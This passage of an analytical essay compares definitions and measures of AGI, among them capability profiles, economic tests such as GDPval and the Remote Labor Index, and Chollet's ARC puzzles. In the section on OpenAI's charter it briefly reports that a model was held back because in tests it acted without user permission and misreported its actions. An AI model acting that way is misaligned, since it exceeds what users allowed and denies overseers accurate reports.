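The number p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1, the score is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter. As p falls further, the score approaches that of the weakest domain. For two domains with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean 30 and the harmonic mean 18. Fourati calculates the score for all values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

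On this measure, GPT-4's score drops from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24, which puts GPT-5 about a quarter of the way to AGI instead of more than half. (His starting figure of 58 is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

These figures are less exact than they look. A zero in any domain would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, which would fall to 8 if the number were a thousand times smaller and to 0 without the substitution. The final score of 24 depends less on this number, but it depends on the range of p, which Fourati also chose. Under that range, a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score a little under 40, compared with an ordinary average of 90.

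Fourati defends his measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, closer to 24% than to 58%. But the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of the way to AGI are different quantities, and there is no particular reason for them to agree.

The strict measure is sensible for a job that needs every ability. An assistant that forgets each client overnight can't make up for it with skill at mathematics. But the measure seems too harsh as a test of whether something is intelligent at all. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, compares language models with people who have Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that damages the ability to form new memories. He does not think such deficits stop a person from being generally intelligent.

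The two means also measure progress differently. Fourati considers raising only GPT-5's memory storage score, from 0 to 30 out of 100. With the scores in the table, the ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 54. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the similar point that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

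### A profile instead of a score

DeepMind's later paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties that a general intelligence should have, with a separate result for each instead of a combined total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Because learning has its own result, it is harder to overlook than a single task in a long list.

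Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions and reporting, for each faculty, the percentage of people the system outperforms. The tasks should be private, so that the answers cannot be in the training data, and an independent party should check the results. The sample should represent adults who have finished upper secondary school. This is a lower standard than Morris and colleagues' skilled adults, and they chose it because real-world work draws on knowledge that people mostly acquire through schooling.

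Tools complicate the comparison. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users get the whole system anyway. But if a system looks up the date of a battle on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They say the people in the sample should at least have the same tools.

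Burnell and colleagues have so far only proposed this. The three profiles they publish describe hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are largely missing.

They say that a system above the median in all ten faculties matches the abilities of at least half the people in the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people in that half differ from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real share must be larger, but it is still well short of half. An AI that is above the median in every faculty would therefore have a more even set of strengths than most people do.

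### The claim that models are already there

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. According to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, they start from the common definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

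Chen and colleagues base their argument on holding machines and people to the same standard. Individual humans are the clearest example of general intelligence, yet none is free of error or has mastered every field, so it is unfair to require either of a machine. People also judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. Chen and colleagues want to judge models the same way, using evidence that accumulates in three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say the best models have reached the first two, and few humans reach the third.

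They answer objections in a similar way. Models make things up, but people also have false memories. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Models need far more examples than children do, but they argue that slower learning doesn't make the resulting ability any less, just as a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength plays as well as one who took a year. Nor do they think models must set their own goals, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent without doing so.

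This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker one for the claim that the models meet the definition Chen and colleagues began with. In a comment on the Daily Nous article, Daniel Story notes that they first define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call that standard anthropocentric when critics mention tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

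Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that good results on known tests do not show flexibility in unfamiliar situations, especially when developers train models on material that closely resembles the tests. They cite an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models' ratings often agreed with people's, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often became less confident or declined to judge, while the models still gave confident verdicts. A tester who looked only at the ratings would have missed this difference, which matters in practice.

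Some of their other arguments are less convincing. Their evidence that AI has had little economic effect comes from studies published between 2023 and 2025, which predate the models Chen and colleagues had in mind. They also reject definitions based on behaviour, yet cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of the term. Legg and Hutter's measure is based entirely on behaviour, so even a giant table of stored answers would score highly.

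The philosopher Tim Maudlin, another commenter on Daily Nous, uses such a table against Chen and colleagues. He argues that it could produce all the right outputs and nobody would call it intelligent. This may not persuade a reader who cares only about what a system can do. His second point is harder to dismiss. He argues that when people infer intelligence from behaviour, they use everything else they know about whoever is behaving, and that it is not bias to draw different conclusions about a human and a computer.

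This seems the strongest reply to Chen and colleagues, because it undermines their claim that people accept much weaker evidence from each other. Someone who wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also remember a conversation from yesterday, learn to use a new coffee machine and notice that a friend is upset. Nobody needs to test her on these, because people generally have such abilities. GPT-5's scores show that a model can be good at mathematics without having them. A gold medal is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, and testers have to check the model's other abilities directly.

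### The five cases

Morris and colleagues placed AlphaZero on their grid themselves. The other entries are estimates.

| Case | Levels of AGI | Ten-ability score | Chen and colleagues' argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Superhuman but narrow | Close to 0 | Fails, like a pocket calculator |
| GPT-3 | Emerging at most | Probably below GPT-4's 27% | Fails at the expert tier |
| Bundle of specialists | Competent or higher, unless learning new skills is compulsory | High, with a specialist for each ability | Passes if it covers enough fields |
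| Ordinary adult | Depends on the list of tasks | Below 100% | Passes by assumption |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least Emerging, possibly Competent | None published by Hendrycks and colleagues | Passes |

AlphaZero's lack of breadth is enough to make it fail, however well it plays board games. The bundle does well because all three approaches are based on results. It is most likely to fail on tasks that require learning during the test, such as working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback on each attempt.

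A single adult does not clearly pass. On the Levels, she is near the median for tasks that almost everyone practises, such as conversation, but far below the median contract lawyer at drafting contracts. If the list consists mostly of professional tasks, she is at Level 1, the same level as the chatbots of 2023. Morris and colleagues say that individual people are generally intelligent despite their uneven abilities, but their threshold is based on skilled adults, so it does not guarantee that an individual will meet it.

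She would probably also score below 100% on the ten abilities. Many well-educated people could not answer the sample questions about the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule or the role of Iran's Guardian Council. A blind professor would lose most of the 10 points for visual processing and the 4 for visual working memory, so she could not score far above 86%, yet she would clearly have general intelligence. The score is more useful for finding a machine's gaps than for deciding whether it has general intelligence.

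Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the standard used. Forrester says it does in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Chen and colleagues' reasoning would also qualify Astra, since they accepted earlier, weaker models. To place it at Level 2, a tester would have to show that it matches the median skilled adult on most of an agreed list of cognitive tasks, but no such list exists. The ten-ability definition has a list, but Astra would need full marks in every domain, including memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero.

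## Doing most paid work

Under economic definitions, an AGI is a machine that can do the work people do for pay, regardless of how its memory or reasoning compares with theirs. Anyone comparing machines with people has to choose tasks and decide how much each one counts. Economic definitions take the tasks and their weights from the labour market, which already divides work into jobs and sets a wage for each.

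### The employment test

In 2005 Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. According to the extract in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, AI programs pass the employment test if they can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs included paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson (2008) repeated the sample in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* and added that the full list, from the website America's Job Bank, had more than 1,500 jobs. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of them, and he asked what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of these jobs.

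"Acceptably" is a modest standard, because a machine can meet it without outperforming anyone. But the list is demanding, and a system confined to a computer would fail at many of the jobs on it.

Nilsson also noticed that jobs disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, as making buggy whips did. *What is AGI?* (2013), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, points out that he therefore relaxed the test partway through his article, so that machines need only be able to automate the jobs, even if nobody uses them to do so. This makes the test fairer, since an employer may keep human staff because of a law or a union contract, but it also means that employment statistics can't show whether a machine has passed. MIRI suggested fixing a list of important jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial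 driver's licence.

### Taking the Charter apart

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The charter dates from April 2018, according to The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported. The charter's definition is still the best-known economic one, but almost every word in it needs interpretation.

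"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs constant supervision, but the charter doesn't specify how long the system must work alone or how often it may ask for help, as human employees also do. A system can also be autonomous without being reliable. According to an opinion piece in Infobae, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 because in tests it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and did not always properly report what it had done. Employers don't want that much autonomy, so a sensible reading of the definition would treat staying within instructions as part of doing the job.

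"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A program that translates slightly worse than a professional, but at a thousandth of the price, may take most of her customers. Conversely, chess programs play better than every professional, but people still pay to watch humans play.

Whether a system can do "most" paid work depends on how work is measured, such as by number of jobs or by total wages. In an economy of 60 cleaners who earn $30,000 a year and 40 lawyers who earn $150,000, a system that can do all the legal work and none of the cleaning covers 40% of the jobs but 77% of the wages.

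To be usable, a definition based on doing most paid work also has to fix a list of jobs and prices at some date. In 1800 most people worked on farms, so judged against the work of that time, tractors and combine harvesters come close to AGI, although they need drivers. If the definition instead refers to whatever work people are currently paid to do, machines might never do most of it, however capable they become. Once software does bookkeeping very cheaply, bookkeeping makes up a smaller share of the economy's value, and people move into jobs that the software can't do.

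"Economically valuable" makes the definition depend on which work is paid. Childcare counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does, although it takes the same abilities. The definition also ignores abilities that hardly anyone pays for, such as learning a board game from the rules in the box, unless a job needs them. It does cover physical work, because people pay for a great deal of it and the charter makes no exception for it. However, people who test systems against the definition usually leave physical work out.

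The plural "systems" leaves open whether a single system must be broad enough to do most of the work. If many systems can do it between them, an economy full of specialised software could meet the definition even if no program in it could do more than one job.

### No requirement about preparation

Nilsson's test, like the charter, doesn't limit how developers prepare a system, so the bundle of specialists passes if it can do enough jobs.

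Nilsson argued against building special-purpose systems and for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, in an abstract reproduced in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). But this was advice on how to reach the goal, and his test doesn't check whether a system was built that way. Adams and colleagues adopted his goal and added the requirement that a new task should not require reprogramming. They were objecting to systems like Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move Watson into insurance, people would have had to reprogram it and score relevant data by hand, which Adams and colleagues compare to performing brain surgery on a person each time she faces a new sort of task.

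MIRI's article contains the same tension. It describes a "Kludge AI" assembled from the best narrow programs and says this would not be a general intelligence, because it wouldn't necessarily be able to transfer what it learned from one domain to another. Yet the article's author leaned toward Nilsson's test as a working definition. If developers improved the Kludge AI one job at a time, it would eventually pass that test but still lack the ability to transfer what it learned, so the two judgments would conflict.

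Ignoring preparation is reasonable if the aim is to predict what happens to workers, since a paralegal who loses her job to a narrow system is as unemployed as one who loses it to a general system. The difference between the systems matters later, when people move into new kinds of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs they took next. A bundle of narrow systems has the same weakness, since it needs new data for each new occupation. Mazeika and colleagues think that an AI able to do all current remote work "without overfitting" could probably do new jobs as they arise. Overfitting means matching the training examples so closely that performance drops on anything different, so their condition restores a requirement about preparation that the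 economic definition lacks.

### Comparing finished pieces of work

Goldfeder and colleagues classify the charter's definition as "not assessable" because the list of tasks keeps growing. This seems too strict, because a tester can estimate the share of work a system can do by sampling tasks, as a pollster samples voters. The difficulty is getting a representative sample.

OpenAI's own attempt is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital tasks, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document.

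Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's on a public subset of 220 tasks, without being told which was which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Infobae gives 12.4% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a result OpenAI reported in December 2025. In September 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test, replaced the human professional with an AI model as the fixed point of its scale. This is convenient for ranking models, but such a ranking can't show whether any of them outperforms humans.

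The tasks exclude conversations with colleagues, proprietary software and knowledge that people pick up on the job, so a score of 70.9% does not mean that the model can do 70.9% of the work in these occupations. The requests are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, leaving out hints about where to find data or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Even a perfect score would apply only to occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year, well under half of American wages.

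Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate how much time an employer would save if a professional checked everything the model produced. A task takes the professional 404 minutes on average, and checking the model's version takes 109. If w is the model's win rate, M is the time the model takes, and the professional does the task herself whenever the model loses, the expected time is

M + 109 + (1 − w) × 404

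For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes and w is 0.39, so the total is about 360 minutes. GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it makes the whole process only 1.12 times as fast. Even if GPT-5 never lost, checking its work would keep the speed-up below four times. Nearly all the possible gain depends on not having to check, so the words "highly autonomous" matter a great deal in the charter's definition. Skipping the checks is risky, because experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing products would have been catastrophic in real use, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis.

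### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork, had already completed. Mazeika and colleagues bought the projects or got permission to use them. The fields include architecture, product design, video, audio, games and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and the input files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

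At launch in October 2025, the highest rate was 2.5%, for an agent called Manus. Its successes were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 of the total of about $144,000, so Manus automated only 1.2% of the work by value. In a July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1% for Fable 5. The center also used a stronger harness, the software around the model that feeds it inputs and passes on its actions, so the increase may not be due entirely to the models.

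The two tests can give very different results for the same model. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

The size of the job explains part of the gap. A GDPval task takes a professional about 7 hours on average, and a Remote Labor Index project takes about 29. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client rejects it if any part is unusable. If an agent gets each part right 70% of the time, and its failures are independent, it gets all ten right in 0.7¹⁰ of cases, or about 2.8%. The failures that Mazeika and colleagues found are consistent with this explanation. About 36% of the agents' results were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Typical failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house that changed appearance from one 3D view to the next.

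Results also depend on the kind of work. Many GDPval tasks involve documents and spreadsheets, but an agent on the Remote Labor Index often has to watch a video or play a game to find its own mistakes, and the agents of 2025 were bad at this. They were better at writing reports, making logos and coding interactive charts.

Differences in grading probably don't explain the gap. GDPval is stricter in one respect, since a usable product still loses if the professional's is better. When experts looked again at GPT-5's losing work, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar".

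Both tests have the weakness that someone has already turned the job into a clear, self-contained assignment. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness, but they argue that high scores would not imply that AI could take over entire digital professions. Aguilera Briones similarly considers it indeterminate whether a system meets the economic definition until there is evidence of machines replacing labour. That demand is reasonable, but it partly undoes Nilsson's change to his test, since a machine may be able to do jobs that employers have not yet given it.

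### How wording moves the forecasts

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers, in two wordings, when machines would be able to do people's work. The researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, as Aguilera Briones reports.

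The second question was about occupations instead of tasks. Both were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the difference. An occupation is mostly made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why they would need another 69 years to do every occupation. The most likely explanation is that people think of something like writing a memo when they read "task", and of everything a surgeon or a head teacher does when they read "occupation".

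A survey published in September 2026 gives a forecast of 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That is five years earlier than the 2023 forecast, a small change compared with the 69 years between the forecasts for the two wordings.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree it has done so. The experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% (half of 80%) than to 50%, and a date comparable with the AI Impacts figures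 would be later than 2050.

Wording can't fully explain the different dates. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks, would also meet the institute's definition, so it should not arrive before that definition is met. Yet the survey's date for it is 2042. The people who answered must disagree about the speed of progress, or have understood the questions in ways their wording doesn't suggest.

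### The five cases

| Case | Nilsson's employment test | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Close to 0% of jobs | Fails |
| GPT-3 | Very few jobs, if any | Fails |
| Bundle of specialists | Passes with an acceptable specialist for every job, including manual ones | Passes if it outperforms people at most work and needs little supervision |
| Ordinary adult | One or a few jobs | Fails |
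| GPT-6 Astra | Some digital jobs at most | Not shown to pass |

AlphaZero does worse under this definition than under any based on learning, because few people make a living from board games. GPT-3 could draft text that someone would pay for, but even GPT-4o, a much later model, had a win rate of only about 12% on GDPval.

The adult fails this definition because she can do only a tiny share of the jobs on the list. MIRI doubted that any single human could pass exams for a long list of jobs, although an unusually skilled one might pass nearly all of them after a lifetime of training. This is a serious objection if the definition is meant to capture general intelligence, because the adult has it. The objection matters much less if the definition is meant to identify machines that could transform the economy, since no single person could transform it by taking over everyone's job.

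Astra can't wash dishes or help a roofer, so it falls well short of doing every job on Nilsson's list. The charter requires only "most" work, and whether Astra meets that condition depends on the unit used to measure work and on whether physical work counts. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional assignments from 55 sub-industries, Astra has a pass rate of 42.6%, compared with 45.9% for the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The test includes only work with outcomes that a tester can verify, so it isn't a random sample of paid work, and even a score above half wouldn't settle whether Astra can do most paid work.

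## Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two systems play chess equally well, the one that needed less preparation is more intelligent. Economic definitions don't distinguish between a system that learned a job quickly and one whose developers spent years preparing it for that job, if both do the job equally well.

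### How developers buy skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contrasts two old ideas of what AI is for. Marvin Minsky wanted machines to do things that require intelligence when people do them. John McCarthy, in a paraphrase that Chollet quotes, wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Chollet thinks the field mostly followed Minsky. Researchers rewarded performance at particular tasks and set no conditions on how a system achieved it, so they got programs that did those tasks and little else.

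Developers can give a program skill at a task by writing in the answers or by supplying data. If an engineer works out the solution to an IQ test question and types it into a program, the program will answer correctly, but only the engineer has shown any intelligence. As an example of skill that comes from data, Chollet imagines a table that stores past situations, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar one. The table hardly generalises, yet with unlimited data it could master any video game. Each extra batch of data would improve its play without making it any better at anything else.

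His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

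Chollet argues that people overrate such programs because skill is good evidence of intelligence in a human. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A program may have acquired the skill in some other way. Chollet can agree with Chen and colleagues that a chess master who learned slowly may play as well as one who learned fast, but he would add that the faster learner is more likely to do well if both took up a different game.

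### Priors, experience and difficulty

To compare learners fairly, Chollet controls for three things. The first is priors, meaning what a system knows about a task before it starts learning it. People are born with some priors. Chollet relies on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that infants already assume that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers and simple spatial relations behave in certain ways. A machine's priors are all the relevant information it starts with, which for a pretrained model includes anything useful it learned in pretraining.

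Experience is the relevant new information that a system receives while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the system must go beyond what worked during training to succeed on the test. The difficulty is zero if the simplest behaviour that worked during training also works on the test.

Chollet uses points on a line to show that the shortest explanation of past data can be poor preparation for new data. Suppose a learner knows that the point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule is that only positive numbers are "true". This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which has the label "true". A longer program that stores both known points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The example doesn't show that longer programs usually do better. Legg and Hutter, who reward agents for preferring simple patterns, would expect the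 shorter rule to be right more often.

Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are also new to its developers. If an engineer looks through a thousand photographs and writes fixed rules for recognising cats, those photographs are new to the program, which has never processed one, but not to the engineer, whose rules already reflect them. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. This is a strict version of the condition, because it also excludes help that reaches the system through its developers' knowledge instead of training data.

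### The formula

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet writes as H. The value H(A | B) is the length of the shortest program that produces A when given B as input, so it is small when B contains most of the information needed to produce A.

Let S be the shortest program that performs a task well enough in the test, and let R be the shortest program that performed best in practice. I₀ is the learner before practice, Iₜ is the learner at step t, and Dₜ is the data it receives at that step. Then:

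Priors: P = (H(S) − H(S | I₀)) / H(S)

Experience: E = Σₜ (H(S | Iₜ) − H(S | Iₜ, Dₜ)) / H(S)

Generalisation difficulty: G = H(S | R, I₀) / H(S)

P is the share of the solution that the learner has at the start. E adds up how much of the missing part the new data at each step could have supplied to a perfect learner. G is the share of the solution still missing given both the initial learner and the best practice program.

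The learner's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks is then:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ_C p(C) × G / (P + E)]

Here θ is the required level of skill and ω is the value the measurer places on reaching it. Each C is a course of practice that brings the learner to that level, and p(C) is its probability, so a learner that often fails to reach the level scores lower. A system scores well if it reaches a useful level of skill at tasks that differ a lot from its practice, while starting with little relevant knowledge and needing little practice.

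Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's. He hopes researchers will find workable approximations, and he doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. He leaves out computing power, time, energy and risk, though he mentions them as possible additions.

### Ten games and ten million games

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game, one after 10 games and the other after 10 million. The solution S is 1,000 bits long, and both systems start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2 for each. Each game contains up to 80 bits of the solution that the player still lacks.

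The fast learner absorbs all 80 bits from each game. After ten games it has the missing 800 bits, so E is 0.8 and P + E is 1. The slow learner absorbs almost nothing from each game, so nearly all the same information is still new to it in the next game, and Chollet's sum counts it again. Over 10 million games this comes to hundreds of millions of bits, and E is well over 100,000.

If G is 0.5 for both, and skill and value are set to 1, the fast learner scores 0.5 and the slow one scores less than 0.000005. Setting G equal favours the slow learner, because after 10 million games it has probably met most of the situations in the test and so has to generalise less.

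Playing more games does not necessarily increase E. If the fast learner went on to play 10 million games too, the extra games would contain nothing new for it, so E would stay the same.

Developers build 950 of the 1,000 bits into a third system, and a single game supplies the last 50. P is 0.95 and E is 0.05, so P + E is 1, as it is for the fast learner. But G is limited because the system starts with 95% of the solution and at most 5% can still be missing. Its score therefore cannot exceed 0.05.

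The formula measures how efficiently a system learns within a chosen range of tasks. A system could learn card games very efficiently and be unable to learn anything else, so a definition of AGI also has to specify the range. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

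*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. This doubt seems right, since a retired judge who now learns slowly may still give better advice than a quick student, and most people would call that advice intelligent. Chollet's definition works better as a way to identify what developers cannot produce just by adding training data or built-in knowledge than as a complete account of intelligence.

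### Adapting with too little, and adapting past humans

Pei Wang, who co-wrote the introduction to AGI theory mentioned earlier, has a related definition that is more specific about the conditions a system works under. He considers a system intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings with "insufficient knowledge and resources" (quoted in Fletcher and Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*).

Wang's term "resources" includes time and computing power, which Chollet's formula omits. A program that searches every possible move may need little experience, so it can do well on Chollet's measure, but only if it has enough time and computing power to finish the search. Under Wang's definition, intelligence is what a system needs when it must act before it can finish. Fletcher and Khan think this usefully separates intelligence from stored competence and brute force. However, Wang's definition doesn't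 quantify "insufficient". It describes a kind of system without giving a way to tell which of two such systems is more intelligent, or how well a system must adapt to count as an AGI.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is closer to Chollet's definition. They also judge a system by how fast it adapts and how many tasks it can adapt to. But they focus on how much time the system takes to learn, while Chollet focuses on how much information it needs. A program that plays millions of games against itself in an afternoon learns quickly in terms of time but very inefficiently by Chollet's formula.

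Goldfeder and colleagues also set a higher level of final skill than Chollet, who compares how efficiently two systems reach the same fixed level, which may be that of a human expert. They want a system that ends up better than people. To build one, they recommend self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, and world models, which predict what will happen next so that a system can plan.

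Their objection to calling the human range general also applies to Chollet, but he disagrees with them less than it sounds, because he also thinks people are specialised and calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". He notes that people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one, a task unlike anything their ancestors had to do. He keeps the human range as his standard because it is the only one that people can currently assess, and he acknowledges that this is a choice.

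### The first ARC puzzles

Along with his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to slide a red shape until it touches a blue one. Only an exactly correct grid counts, and the test-taker gets three attempts.

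The design follows the definition. The puzzles use no words or real-world objects, so that people and machines need only Core Knowledge. Each puzzle comes with so few examples that nobody can learn its rule by repetition. The puzzles differ from one another, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not solve them in advance and write the solutions into their programs.

People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle, but machines did badly for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that its developers had written by hand, which means much of its skill came from human priors. Language models did worse, scoring 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. The amount of training data had grown enormously between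 those two models, so more data alone was not enough to solve the puzzles.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* calls this an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. The announcement also says that o3 had trained on the public training puzzles, which started a dispute.

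OpenAI said that it had used 75% of those puzzles but gave few other details. Critics objected that o3's score therefore couldn't be compared with those of models that had not been trained on them. People at OpenAI denied that they had fine-tuned o3 for the test. Both of OpenAI's statements can be true, because the puzzles could have been part of o3's general training.

OpenAI was allowed to train o3 on the training puzzles. Chollet had published them in 2019 for developers to use, and he suggested that a system could learn Core Knowledge from them. The private puzzles had different rules, which o3 still had to work out. But practice with hundreds of puzzles also teaches a model the format and the kinds of rules that puzzle-makers like, and a person new to the puzzles has had no such practice. Measuring how much this helped would have required testing the same model without the training,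 which ARC Prize had not done at the time of the announcement. ARC Prize later explained that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, so its results could not show how much the training had helped either.

The training probably doesn't explain the whole jump. The puzzles had been on the internet for five years, and earlier models that may well have been trained on them still scored very low. But o3 also needed a lot of computing power. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reports a cost of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in the cheaper mode, or about $17 each. If the price rose in line with the computing power, the expensive mode cost nearly $3,000 a puzzle. The amount of computing power doesn't count against o3 under Chollet's formula, but it would matter under Wang's definition.

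### Practice by the million

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, often several in one puzzle. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes. Scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports some intermediate scores, including 24% for the winner of the 2025 competition, 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and 54% for a system from the company Poetiq that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its own solutions.

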